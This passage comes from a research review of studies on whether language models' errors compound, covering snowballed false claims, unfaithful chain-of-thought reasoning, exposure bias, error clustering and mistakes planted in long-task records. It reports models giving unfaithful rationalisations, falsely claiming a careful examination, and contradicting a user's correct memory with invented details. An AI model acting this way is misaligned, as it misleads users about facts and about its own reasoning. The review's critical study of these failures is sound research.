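Some contradictions are also less clear than they first appear. In the earlier example of John P. Hale, GPT-4's full answer said that he graduated from Bowdoin and later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. When GPT-4 named Bowdoin in the re-query, it repeated part of that answer and didn't clearly withdraw the claim about law school.

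A tendency to answer "No" could also explain this. In the re-query, "No" is always the right answer to a question about a false claim. A model that answered "No" to every question about numbers would get every prime wrong and then reject every false factor, without doing any arithmetic.

Models of that period had strong tendencies of this kind. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* describes a test in which GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 primes in March 2023 but only 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added 500 composite numbers in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and found that neither version could really tell primes from composites. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

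A fixed preference for "No" can't explain the results on flights and senators, where the first answer was a wrong "Yes". GPT-4 also correctly answered "Yes" when asked whether Hale had represented New Hampshire. But such a preference could still explain the results on primes. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests in March 2024, GPT-3.5's error rate on primes had risen from 68% to 95%, while the share of false factors it rejected had risen from 37% to 99%. The model may have become better at division, or it may have become more inclined to say "No". Asking about true factors as well as false ones would distinguish these explanations.

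The third alternative is that the two have a common cause. Something in the model's processing of the question, before it writes anything, may favour both the answer "No" and a factorisation. One could test this by choosing the model's first word. If a model that would have answered "No" is made to start with "Yes" and still lists factors, the earlier processing matters more than the word. If the model lists factors only after "No", and does so even for numbers it would have called prime, the word itself matters.

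No one appears to have published these tests on models released in 2026, and recent work on snowballing uses other designs. Chakrabarti did not ask the models to check their own unsupported claims. *MM-Snowball* (2026) studies conversations about images in which the user's question presupposes an object that isn't there, so the first error is the user's. The blogger shubhamg reports in *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It* that Claude Opus 4.8 told a user they were wrong about a *Seinfeld* episode they had remembered correctly, and invented a girlfriend named Gwen for one of the characters. This looks like a defence of a wrong answer, but the invented details could also have come directly from a false memory of the episode.

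### The same answer to opposite questions

A model can also slant its explanation towards an answer it has not yet written. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2026, first released in March 2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". They told the models to reason step by step before answering yes or no. The two questions have opposite answers, so a model that says "yes" to both must be wrong on one of them.

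Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, tended to answer "yes" both when asked whether the novel *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves* and when asked whether *House of Leaves* is longer than *The Great Hunt*. It put *House of Leaves* at around 700 pages each time, but it gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in seven of ten responses to the first question and around 600 in all ten to the second. The page counts came before the answer, so a written "yes" could not have influenced them.

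Other models defended a wrong answer by changing the argument rather than the facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared latitudes and correctly said no in 198 of 200 responses. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200, often arguing that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

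Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten responses to each question. They flagged a pair if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the worse result matched a general lean towards "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The last column of the table gives the share of flagged pairs in which the model switched arguments.

| Model | Flagged pairs | Switched arguments |
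|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 28% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | 41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 22% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | 8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 15% |
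| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% | 23% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 64,000-token thinking budget | 0.25% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1,024-token thinking budget | 0.04% | 0% |

All these models date from 2024 and 2025. Each of the last seven rows is based on fewer than 25 flagged pairs, so its share of switched arguments is unreliable. Very low rates are also hard to interpret because some questions are ambiguous. One of the researchers checked 300 pairs that had passed the study's filter, and about 2% still looked ambiguous. That is higher than the flagged share for half the models in the table. Ambiguity can't easily explain rates of 7% or 13%.

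More reasoning did not always lower the rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was slightly higher with the larger thinking budget than with the smaller one. It declined to answer for lack of information more often with the smaller budget, and sometimes made up reasons for a yes or a no with the larger one.

Arcuschin and colleagues call this pattern implicit post-hoc rationalisation, though it falls outside the stricter meaning of rationalisation, which requires the answer to be in the text already. They acknowledge that the causal order is uncertain. The wording of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and the model might then derive its answer from them. But different recall can't explain the pairs in which a model switched arguments without changing its facts. Among the eight models with at least 30 flagged pairs, these made up a median of 18%.

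Some evidence from inside one model also suggests that part of its lean toward yes or no was present before it wrote anything. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple predictor that reads a model's internal states, on Llama 3.3 70B's residual stream before it began to reason. The probe predicted about two-thirds of the variation between question types in how often the model would say yes. This was the best result from many layers and positions, and it applies to question types, not individual answers.

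In some of the same study's re-queries, answering "Yes" identifies the fault. On a university-level competition problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers for one case, then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out all the other cases. In a separate chat, the same model agreed that this step was an obviously invalid deduction. A tendency to say "No" can't explain that response, though a tendency to agree could. The final answer was correct, so the model wasn't defending a wrong answer when it falsely claimed to have made a careful examination.

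### Confidence before reasoning

If a model leans toward an answer before it starts reasoning, a stronger lean should affect the reasoning more. Wan, Jia and Li (2025) tested this in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using multiple-choice questions and three small models (Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B). Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief.

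They took the probabilities that a model gives to the answer options without any reasoning as a stand-in for its belief. Its strength is measured by the normalised entropy of those probabilities:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_n ln p_n)/ln n

This is 1 when all n options are equally likely and 0 when one option has all the probability. With five options, the entropy is about 0.29 if the model gives one option 90% and the others 2.5% each.

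They then split the process into two stages, writing the reasoning and choosing an answer from it. A majority vote of four more advanced models determined which answer each piece of reasoning supported. Their main example was Mistral-7B on a test of common sense. When the model's initial belief was stronger, its reasoning tended to be shorter, contain fewer arguments against the other options, and more often conclude in favor of its initial choice. When the model was confidently wrong at the start, reasoning rarely corrected the answer, and most of the errors arose while it was writing the reasoning. Reasoning slightly reduced its accuracy on this test, from 71.1% to 69.0%. On a set of algebra problems, where prior belief should matter less, reasoning raised its accuracy from 21.7% to 34.3%.

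These correlations do not by themselves establish bias. A model may write a short, one-sided explanation because the question is easy and its first choice is right. Wan and colleagues also computed many of the correlations from averages over groups of questions. Averaging smooths out variation, which tends to make relationships look stronger than they are for individual questions.

In another experiment, Wan and colleagues gave a model (the reader) reasoning written by a different model. They chose questions on which this reasoning supported a different answer from the reader's initial choice. Across two datasets, with Mistral and OLMo2 taking turns as the reader, the reader adopted the supported answer 38% to 51% of the time when its initial belief was strong and 57% to 83% of the time when it was weak. The reader had not written the reasoning or stated an answer of its own, so earlier output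 could not explain why it sometimes kept its initial choice. Keeping that choice may have been reasonable, because the reasoning had to be sufficient to reach an answer but not correct, and a confident model is more likely to be right.

Two studies from 2026 also suggest that models can commit to an answer early. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, could often predict a small model's final answer from its internal state just before it began to reason. Their predictions were weakest on logic puzzles, where reasoning improved accuracy most. This suggests that models work out some answers as they write. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared wrong answers from the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on.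 A stable bias towards one wrong answer would produce this pattern, but so would a faulty method that the model repeats each time.

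## Whether errors cluster in freely generated text

The invented flights and false factorisations in the previous section each supported one wrong answer. If mistakes also make further mistakes more likely in general, the errors in a long text should cluster. Errors can also cluster because some parts of a text are harder than others, but reinforcement would be hard to defend if they did not cluster at all.

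### An older dispute about exposure bias

Before researchers checked individual facts, they asked whether a model writes worse when it continues its own text than when it continues a person's. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia articles. They gave it the first 20 tokens of an article, then 20 to 60 more tokens from either the article or the model itself, and had it write the next 20. One of their two metrics is

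EB-M = quality after human text / quality after the model's own text

A ratio above 1 means the model does worse after its own text. He and colleagues scored quality and variety in five ways, for example by counting the short word sequences that the output shared with real articles. All the ratios for this model fell between 0.998 and 1.008, and they grew little or not at all as the prefix got longer.

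EB-M ignores whether the new text fits what came before it. The other metric looks at the model's prediction for the very next word:

EB-C = prediction error after the model's own text / prediction error after human text

Prediction error here means the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for human writing, so He and colleagues used text generated by a 16-layer transformer in its place and trained a 4-layer model on that text. EB-C stayed between 1.00 and 1.03, again without a rising trend.

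He and colleagues also describe an artificial case with a high ratio. Suppose every text has two words, and real texts start with A or B equally often. A model predicts the second word perfectly after B, but its error after A is 0.4, so its average error after real first words is 0.2. If the model starts 90% of its own texts with A, its average error rises to 0.36 and EB-C is 1.8. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a model, because it predicts worst after the word it has supposedly seen most.

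Badly damaged prefixes did cause harm. When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the human prefix, EB-M rose to between 1.06 and 1.10 and EB-C to almost 1.9. But the harm shrank as the model wrote more text after the shuffled words, an effect they call self-recovery. The quality of the writing recovered, but a model can return to fluent prose without correcting a false statement.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion. They gave the smallest GPT-2 model 50-token openings from Wikipedia and let it continue to a length of up to 512 tokens. A GPT-2 model with extra training on Wikipedia served as the reference. At each step, they measured the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. If ε is the average divergence per token on human text, and R is the total over l tokens of the model's own text, then

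excess error = (R − lε)/(lε)

This is zero if the model's own text is no harder for it than human text.

| Decoding method | Excess error | Repeated four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search, 5 beams | 70% | 81% |
| Greedy | 61% | 90% |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that together have 94% probability | 49% | 22% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 19% |
| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 17% |
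| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 16% |

The excess grew almost in proportion to length, so the total error grew faster than length. This growth is far from the quadratic worst case, though Arora and colleagues call it near-quadratic. At 512 tokens, an excess of 61% makes the total error 824 times ε, compared with 512 times ε without accumulation and 512², or about 262,000, times ε under their worst-case bound.

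Both metrics measure excess error. EB-C minus 1 gives the excess at a single position, while Arora and colleagues average it over the whole text. Length probably explains part of the disagreement, because He and colleagues mostly stopped at 80 tokens of context. The distances they used also have an upper limit, whereas a few very bad predictions can dominate KL divergence because it has none.

The references differ too. In the EB-C test, the 4-layer model was trained on text from the same "writer" that later served as its reference. GPT-2 had no special training on Wikipedia, so as its text drifted from encyclopedic style, its predictions could differ more from the reference's without being wrong. The reference also had little training on such text, so its predictions are a doubtful standard there. Much of the excess under greedy decoding may come from loops in which GPT-2 kept repeating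 one sentence.

Neither study checked whether statements were true. Human-written and model-written prefixes also differ in many ways besides their errors, so neither result shows how a single mistake affects the text after it.

### Unsupported claims after unsupported claims

In a July 2026 paper, Chakrabarti checked the facts in answers from 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models came from the Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 families, and all answered without a separate reasoning stage. Most of the prompts came from LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual questions. The others asked for biographies or asked about topics from real chatbot conversations. Claude divided each answer into single claims, usually searched the web for evidence, and labelled each claim supported or unsupported. No person checked a sample of the labels.

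These are the rates behind the rise in relative risk from 1.08 to 1.71, for Qwen3 answers that contained both kinds of claim:

| Model | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 74% | 80% | 6 points | 1.08 |
| 1.7B | 48% | 68% | 20 points | 1.40 |
| 4B | 39% | 60% | 21 points | 1.54 |
| 8B | 29% | 50% | 21 points | 1.71 |

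The difference widens sharply from the smallest model to the second smallest, then stays flat. The ratio keeps rising only because the rate after a supported claim keeps falling. Including answers without any supported claims makes the differences larger, but they follow the same pattern, at 21, 40, 42 and 42 points.

The smallest model has less room for a difference because it is already wrong 74% of the time after a supported claim. Odds ratios account for this better, and they are 1.4, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.4, again one jump followed by very little change. With greedy decoding on a smaller set of 32 prompts, even the ratio did not rise steadily. It was 2.14 for the 4B model and 1.79 for the 14B model.

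Chakrabarti's other evidence that "bigger models snowball mistakes faster" is the rise in unsupported claims from the start of an answer to its end. The paper gives this as a percentage of the starting rate. Multiplying the two gives the rise in percentage points, here for Qwen3 on LongFact++:

| Model | Rate at start | Relative rise | Rise in points | Rate at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 13.9% | 9 | 72% |
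| 1.7B | 38.3% | 48.5% | 19 | 57% |
| 4B | 26.5% | 86.6% | 23 | 49% |
| 8B | 21.2% | 96.6% | 20 | 42% |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82.1% | 15 | 34% |
| 32B | 11.1% | 152.8% | 17 | 28% |

The relative rise is 11 times as large for the biggest model as for the smallest, but the rise in points is only about twice as large. The biggest model's rise in points is also smaller than the 1.7B model's. The 32B model's rate of unsupported claims at the end of its answers is about the same as the 4B model's rate at the start.

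The other families show a similar levelling off or a modest increase. The rise is 13 and 19 points for the two OLMo models, and 13, 21 and 20 points for the three Llama models. On biographies, the largest Qwen3 model (32B) does have the largest rise, at 32 points, compared with 26 for the 4B model and 20 for the 14B model. But these estimates are very uncertain, and a simpler straight-line fit gives a rise of 22 points for the 32B model and 24 for the 4B model.

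So the decline also occurs in larger models, and it accounts for a larger share of their errors because they make fewer errors at the start. Above about 4 billion parameters, however, there's little sign that errors build up faster in absolute terms.

### Subtopics and the supply of known facts

The rise in errors over the course of an answer explains very little of the clustering. If errors were otherwise independent, a rise from 21% to 42% would make the error rate only about 2 points higher after an unsupported claim than after a supported one. The 8B model's difference was 21 points.

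Differences between subtopics could explain much more of the clustering. An answer about a virus might cover its discovery, which the model has learned well, and then the dates of a minor outbreak, which it hasn't. Suppose 60% of an answer is on familiar subtopics, where 20% of claims are unsupported, and 40% is on unfamiliar ones, where 65% are. Suppose also errors don't affect each other and neighbouring claims share a subtopic. The next claim will then be unsupported 51% of the time after an unsupported claim and 30% of the time after a supported one. These invented rates almost reproduce the 8B model's 50% and 29% without any reinforcement.

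A model is more familiar with some subtopics than others within an answer, even a mixed one. This might also explain why the difference jumps between the two smallest models, since a model that gets nearly everything wrong has few familiar subtopics.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, tested several explanations directly, using biographies GPT-4o wrote of 183 people. An automatic checker compared each fact with Wikipedia and, if necessary, with Google results. It agreed with human judges on 89% of the facts in a sample. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones.

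One possible cause is that a long context makes it harder to write accurately. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a 200-word section on a person's career after a section on their early life, which varied in length. Accuracy in the career section was almost the same after about 100 words of early life (92.5%) as after about 400 (92.3%).

Zhao and colleagues then compared 400 words on a single topic with 400 words divided between two topics, combining the results so that both versions covered the same topics equally. For early life and career, accuracy was 86.0% when each answer stayed on one topic and 88.3% when it covered both. Accuracy improved by similar amounts for the other pairs of topics. They conclude that GPT-4o first uses the facts it recalls most reliably, then turns to less certain ones when it must write more about the same topic. This would make errors more common later in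 an answer even if earlier errors did not cause later ones.

They also measured clustering by marking each unsupported fact in a biography as 1 and each supported fact as 0, then calculating the sequence's autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each value and a later one. The calculation subtracts each biography's average, which largely removes differences in how well GPT-4o knows each person. The correlation was about 0.1 for adjacent facts and close to zero for facts further apart. Adjacent facts often come from the same sentence, so even the 0.1 may partly reflect single mistakes counted as two errors.

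In a sequence of 0s and 1s with a steady error rate, this correlation equals the difference between the error rates after an error and after a correct fact. GPT-4o's difference was therefore about 10 percentage points, half that of Qwen3-8B. If 9% of GPT-4o's facts are wrong, its error rate is roughly 18% after an error and 8% after a correct fact, a ratio of 2.2. GPT-4o therefore shows more clustering than Qwen3-8B when measured by the ratio but less when measured by the difference. This is another reason not to treat a high ratio in a more accurate model as a sign of faster snowballing.

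Zhao and colleagues also changed facts in the first sentence of each biography, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o write the rest. Accuracy in the second sentence was 91.5%, compared with 92.0% after the original sentence. Across all later sentences, it was 91.2% with the false opening and 90.8% with the original. This suggests that one false detail doesn't generally make GPT-4o less accurate. However, a wrong birth date needs little justification in later text and implies little about a person's career, so the result doesn't rule out rationalisation of more consequential mistakes.

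### An intervention with help from a stronger model

Chakrabarti tried to establish causation by changing the model's predictions as it wrote. The method starts from a measure of disagreement with a stronger model, usually a larger one from the same family. For each possible next token x,

δ(x) = ln p(x) − ln s(x)

where p is the smaller model's probability and s the stronger model's. A large positive value means that the smaller model rates the token much higher than the stronger one does. Averaged over the smaller model's own probabilities, δ is the KL divergence between the two. Its average square splits into two parts:

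average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls the first part squared bias and the second risk. For example, if the smaller model gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the stronger model gives them 50% each, δ is 0.59 for the first token and −1.61 for the second. Weighted by the smaller model's probabilities, the average of δ is 0.37 and the average of δ² is 0.57, of which 0.14 is squared bias and 0.43 is risk.

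When a model begins its first unsupported claim, both parts rise, and so does the model's uncertainty about the next token. The uncertainty falls halfway back within one token, while the square root of the risk takes three to five tokens to do so. Chakrabarti theorizes that the model then writes confidently in a state likely to produce another false claim. However, three to five tokens is shorter than most sentences, and the risk then settles close to its earlier level. For Qwen3-8B, the square root of the risk goes from 0.75 before the claim to 1.51 at the peak and back to 0.82.

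The words between two claims offer some further support. After an unsupported claim, Qwen3-14B was in a confident but high-risk state for 40% of the words before the next claim if that claim was also unsupported, and for 23% if it was supported. The difference was much smaller in Qwen3-8B (44% and 38%) and slightly reversed in the 1.7B model.

For the intervention, the stronger model ran alongside the smaller one. Whenever the smaller model gave unusually little probability to the stronger model's favourite token, the program adjusted the smaller model's predictions for two tokens. The new probabilities were proportional to

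p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

where μ is the original average of δ. The program chose λ to reduce the variance, for instance to half its original value, and ν to keep the average of δ at μ. Tokens with an unusually high or low δ therefore became less likely.

| Model | Answers | Unsupported claims, unchanged | Unsupported claims, adjusted | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21 | 37% | 22% | 41% |
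| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 35% | 13% | 63% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 22% | 9% | 60% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 22 | 61% | 39% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 86 | 54% | 22% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84 | 46% | 12% | 74% |

The adjusted answers were about as long as the originals and made nearly as many claims, so the models did not improve by saying less. Increasing the variance instead of reducing it did not help the Qwen3 and OLMo models, which suggests that merely disturbing the output isn't enough. But the figures in the table overstate the typical benefit, because Chakrabarti chose the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results.

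A more basic difficulty is that the stronger model's knowledge enters through δ. Chakrabarti correctly argues that keeping the average fixed prevents this model from simply supplying the answer, since the adjustment also suppresses tokens that it strongly favours. But the adjustment can still sharply reduce the probability of a token that the stronger model rates as very unlikely. Suppose the smaller model gives three possible dates 50%, 40% and 10%, and the stronger model gives them 32%, 67% and 1%. Halving the variance while keeping the average fixed changes the smaller model's probabilities to 69%, 27.5% and 3.5%. The third date loses about two-thirds of its probability, although the second date, the stronger model's top choice, also loses some.

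The unsupported claims could therefore become rarer even if earlier mistakes had no influence on later ones. Applying the same adjustment after supported claims would help separate the two explanations. If it prevented just as many errors there, the benefit would come from the stronger model's knowledge, not from removing the influence of earlier errors.

In another version, Chakrabarti adjusted only the words between two consecutive unsupported claims. This prevented the second unsupported claim in 21% to 60% of cases. But the test included only cases where the second claim was unsupported, so almost any change that led the model to write a different claim would have produced some improvement. After the adjustment, Qwen3-8B's second claim was supported 33% or 39% of the time, depending on the setting, compared with half of the claims that follow an unsupported one in its ordinary mixed answers.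 The selected cases may have been harder than average, but without a random change of similar size for comparison, the benefit is difficult to judge.

### Errors that never reach the answer

A reasoning model can write a false step, abandon it and still answer correctly, whereas every false claim in a factual answer reaches the reader. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) traced what happened to false steps in reasoning about 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME) and 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Gemini models divided each piece of reasoning into steps, linked every step to the earlier ones it drew on, and judged whether it was correct. An error counted as unused if no chain of links connected it to a final answer.

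| Task | Model | Errors | Unused | Used in a correct answer | Used in a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | QwQ-32B | 123 | 79.7% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1 | 215 | 89.3% | 3.7% | 7.0% |
| AIME | GPT-oss-120B | 61 | 63.9% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| AIME | Qwen2.5-32B | 83 | 33.7% | 3.6% | 62.7% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| GPQA | QwQ-32B | 3,398 | 82.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% |
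| GPQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 2,928 | 86.4% | 5.3% | 8.3% |
| GPQA | GPT-oss-120B | 1,409 | 75.2% | 7.7% | 17.1% |
| GPQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 438 | 39.0% | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| GPQA | DeepSeek-V3 | 405 | 28.9% | 11.6% | 59.5% |

Lee and colleagues studied errors by QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss, reasoning models from 2024 and 2025. They report that 79.6% of the errors went unused and 14.4% led to a wrong answer. Each figure is an average of six rates, but if every error counts equally, the figures are 83% and 11%. Errors by Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, which are not reasoning models, usually reached the answer, except for DeepSeek-V3's on AIME.

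Lee and colleagues examined 30 unused errors by hand. In 12 cases, the model had switched to another approach, and in 10 it had corrected the error. Three errors followed from an assumption that the model later rejected, which may be a normal part of a proof by contradiction. Two were irrelevant to the problem, and the remaining three counted as unused only because the annotation had missed a link. The error labels are less reliable. The researchers fully agreed with the automatic judge on 61% of 153 steps it had marked as wrong, and partly agreed on another 19%.

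Errors can cluster and still be unused, meaning that they don't affect the answer. A model might start with an unsuitable formula, write eight wrong steps with it, reach an impossible result and then solve the problem another way. All eight errors are close together, and none affects the answer. They might be inherited from the formula or be new errors that the bad start made more likely, but counting how many reach the answer can't distinguish these cases. A single slip in an otherwise correct solution can also make the answer wrong without any clustering. Chakrabarti's results for direct factual answers are therefore compatible with the high share of unused errors in reasoning.

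"Unused" also means only that no later step in the written text logically relies on the step. Lee and colleagues tested whether hiding a step from the attention of QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B changed their predictions for later steps. The strength of these effects matched the logical links between steps only slightly better than a baseline that linked each step to the ones just before it. An abandoned error may therefore still influence what a model writes later.

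## Errors planted in the record of a long task

Experimenters can write a model's earlier answers themselves, making them right or wrong without changing the questions, so difficulty no longer confounds the comparison. Sinha and colleagues did this in September 2025 with their running-sum task. They found that models make more mistakes when the record contains earlier mistakes, and named the effect *self-conditioning*.

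### The running sum

Each conversation starts with a dictionary that assigns each of 100 five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user supplies one word, and the model adds its value to the running total and replies with only the new total. The model doesn't need outside knowledge or a plan, because the dictionary is in the prompt and the user chooses each word.

The main measure is turn accuracy. Like the step accuracy described earlier, it scores each update of the total whether or not the previous total was right.

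Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all without written reasoning. Every model except the smallest in each family got the first turn right in all runs. Qwen3-32B did best, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes after 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on, which a constant error rate can't explain. The models stayed almost perfect over long conversations when they only had to look up words or only had to add pairs of numbers, so the difficulty came from doing both while keeping a total.

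The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or the growing number of mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, a fall in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 reflects length. The conversation is equally long in every version, so any further fall when some answers are wrong reflects the errors. In an invented example, a model scores 98% at turn 1, 90% at turn 100 if all the earlier answers are correct, and 70% if half of them are wrong. Length then accounts for 8 percentage points of the loss and the errors for 20.

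Accuracy fell both with the length of the record and with the errors in it. At turn 100, accuracy was below its starting level even after an error-free record, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the record rose. Larger models did better after an error-free record, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy also fell when the record contained errors.

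Sinha and colleagues also say that self-conditioning increases with model size. That is harder to establish, because a model that scores almost 100% after an error-free record can lose more percentage points than one that scores 50%.

The design only partly reflects ordinary use. It varies only the overall error rate of a record, so it doesn't show what a single mistake does or whether recent mistakes matter more than old ones. Also, a program, rather than the model, chose the errors. A model that is usually right would hardly ever produce a record with half the sums wrong, so the results at low error rates are the most relevant to its normal behaviour.

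### What thinking changes

Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning is a harmful form of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A record full of wrong totals resembles a long list of examples in which the assistant gets sums wrong, so another wrong sum is a likely continuation. This is similar to the inference about careful and careless writers described earlier. In-context learning would also explain why scale doesn't help, since larger models are better at continuing patterns. But the experiment does not distinguish this explanation from a simpler one, in which inconsistent totals make it harder for the model to find the number it should add to. Both are consistent with the steady fall in accuracy.

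Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, by contrast, kept about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning had trained these models to get answers right, which may weaken their tendency to write whatever is likely to come next. The chat format also removes old reasoning from the record, so the model reasons afresh at each turn.

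To separate these reasons, one would vary the training and the treatment of old reasoning independently. The reported tests cover only part of that comparison:

| Model | Old reasoning kept in the record | Old reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model told to reason step by step | Accuracy fell as errors rose | Model stopped reasoning |
| Qwen3 with thinking enabled | Not reported | Accuracy stayed stable |

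The two usable results differ in both respects, so either one could explain the contrast. A test that kept the old reasoning in a thinking model's record would help to decide between the two explanations. The result for ordinary models is also uncertain, because Sinha and colleagues used a program to generate the flawed reasoning. They had to do this because changing only the final answers would have left the record with correct calculations followed by wrong totals.

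Other evidence suggests that rewarding correct answers is not enough. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models on problems with checkable answers, but this did not protect the models against wrong answers planted in a conversation. When the training conversations included planted mistakes, the models did 43% to 60% better in such conversations than after training without them. The models had only 2 to 4 billion parameters and were not trained to write long reasoning, so the result may not carry over to Qwen3's thinking mode.

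Sinha and colleagues inspected the thinking models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers, which is hard to reconcile with the scoring. Suppose that the record shows 43, the true total is 42 and the next word is worth 8. A model that adds up all the words again will write 50, but turn accuracy as defined counts only 51, the sum of 43 and 8, as correct. Such a model should score close to zero when every earlier answer is wrong. So either the models did use the last total, or the scoring accepted true totals. If it accepted *only* true totals, part of the decline in the other models could be inherited error, because a correct addition to a wrong total would count as a mistake. Reporting how often each model wrote 50 and how often it wrote 51 would settle this.

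### A counter that stays wrong

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored several parts of a long task separately. Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, received up to 400 records one at a time. For each, it had to write how many records it had processed, copy a code, add two integers and copy a random token. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The model's own answers stayed in the record. Under these conditions, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps on a Mac or in another 8,000 on an Nvidia machine.

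At about step 100 of each run, Serval then changed the count in the model's latest answer to 10 above the true value and let the run continue to step 200. Sixteen to 20 steps after the change, the count was still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. In a second version, Serval put a line stating the last valid count before every later message, and all 20 runs returned to the true count within two steps.

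This is an inherited error. If the answer for record 100 is given as 110, the model writes 111 for the next record, which follows correctly from 110. The task also required the model to carry the count forward from its previous answer. The experiment shows how long a wrong value can last, and that the model will use a correct value if given one.

Reinforcement would require the model to get worse at something else, such as copying or addition. Serval does not report its error rates on those steps for the runs with the shifted count. Even if it did, the 20 runs would contain only about 13 such errors at the model's usual rate, so only a large increase would be visible.

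Other runs provide indirect evidence. In these, Serval inserted a block of text before each message, either irrelevant prose and codes or a list of the codes already seen. Both kinds of text made the count wrong in all 20 runs on each machine. The table shows how often the model then made a mistake in the code or the sum.

| Machine | Inserted text | Lines with a wrong count | Errors in code or sum | Ratio to no text (95% interval) |
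|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac | None | 0% | 0.70% | |
| Mac | Irrelevant | 68% | 0.67% | 0.96 (0.59–1.6) |
| Mac | Codes already seen | 84% | 0.59% | 0.84 (0.52–1.4) |
| Nvidia | None | 0% | 0.77% | |
| Nvidia | Irrelevant | 63% | 0.58% | 0.75 (0.49–1.2) |
| Nvidia | Codes already seen | 84% | 0.57% | 0.74 (0.45–1.2) |

Copying and addition did not get noticeably worse while most of the counts were wrong. But the intervals are wide, and the one for irrelevant text on the Mac includes an increase of about 60%. The inserted text could also have affected copying and addition directly, which could hide an effect of the wrong count or be mistaken for one.

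A better comparison keeps the irrelevant text in both versions and adds an exact reminder of the count to one. Over 20 runs of 200 steps, the count was wrong on 37% of lines without the reminder and on none with it. The error rate for the code or sum was 0.73% in both versions (ratio 1.0, 0.67–1.6).

Duplicates gave a different result. The model misjudged whether a code was new in 1.2% of steps without the reminder and 0.25% with it, a ratio of 0.20 (0.079–0.67). Neutral text of the same length did not produce this improvement. This could be reinforcement, with a wrong count making the model worse at an unrelated part of the task. The reminder might also have helped in another way, such as by marking where the irrelevant text ended and the ledger resumed. Serval did not plan this comparison in advance and draws no conclusion from it. A cleaner test would be to shift the count in otherwise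 undisturbed runs and then look at duplicates.

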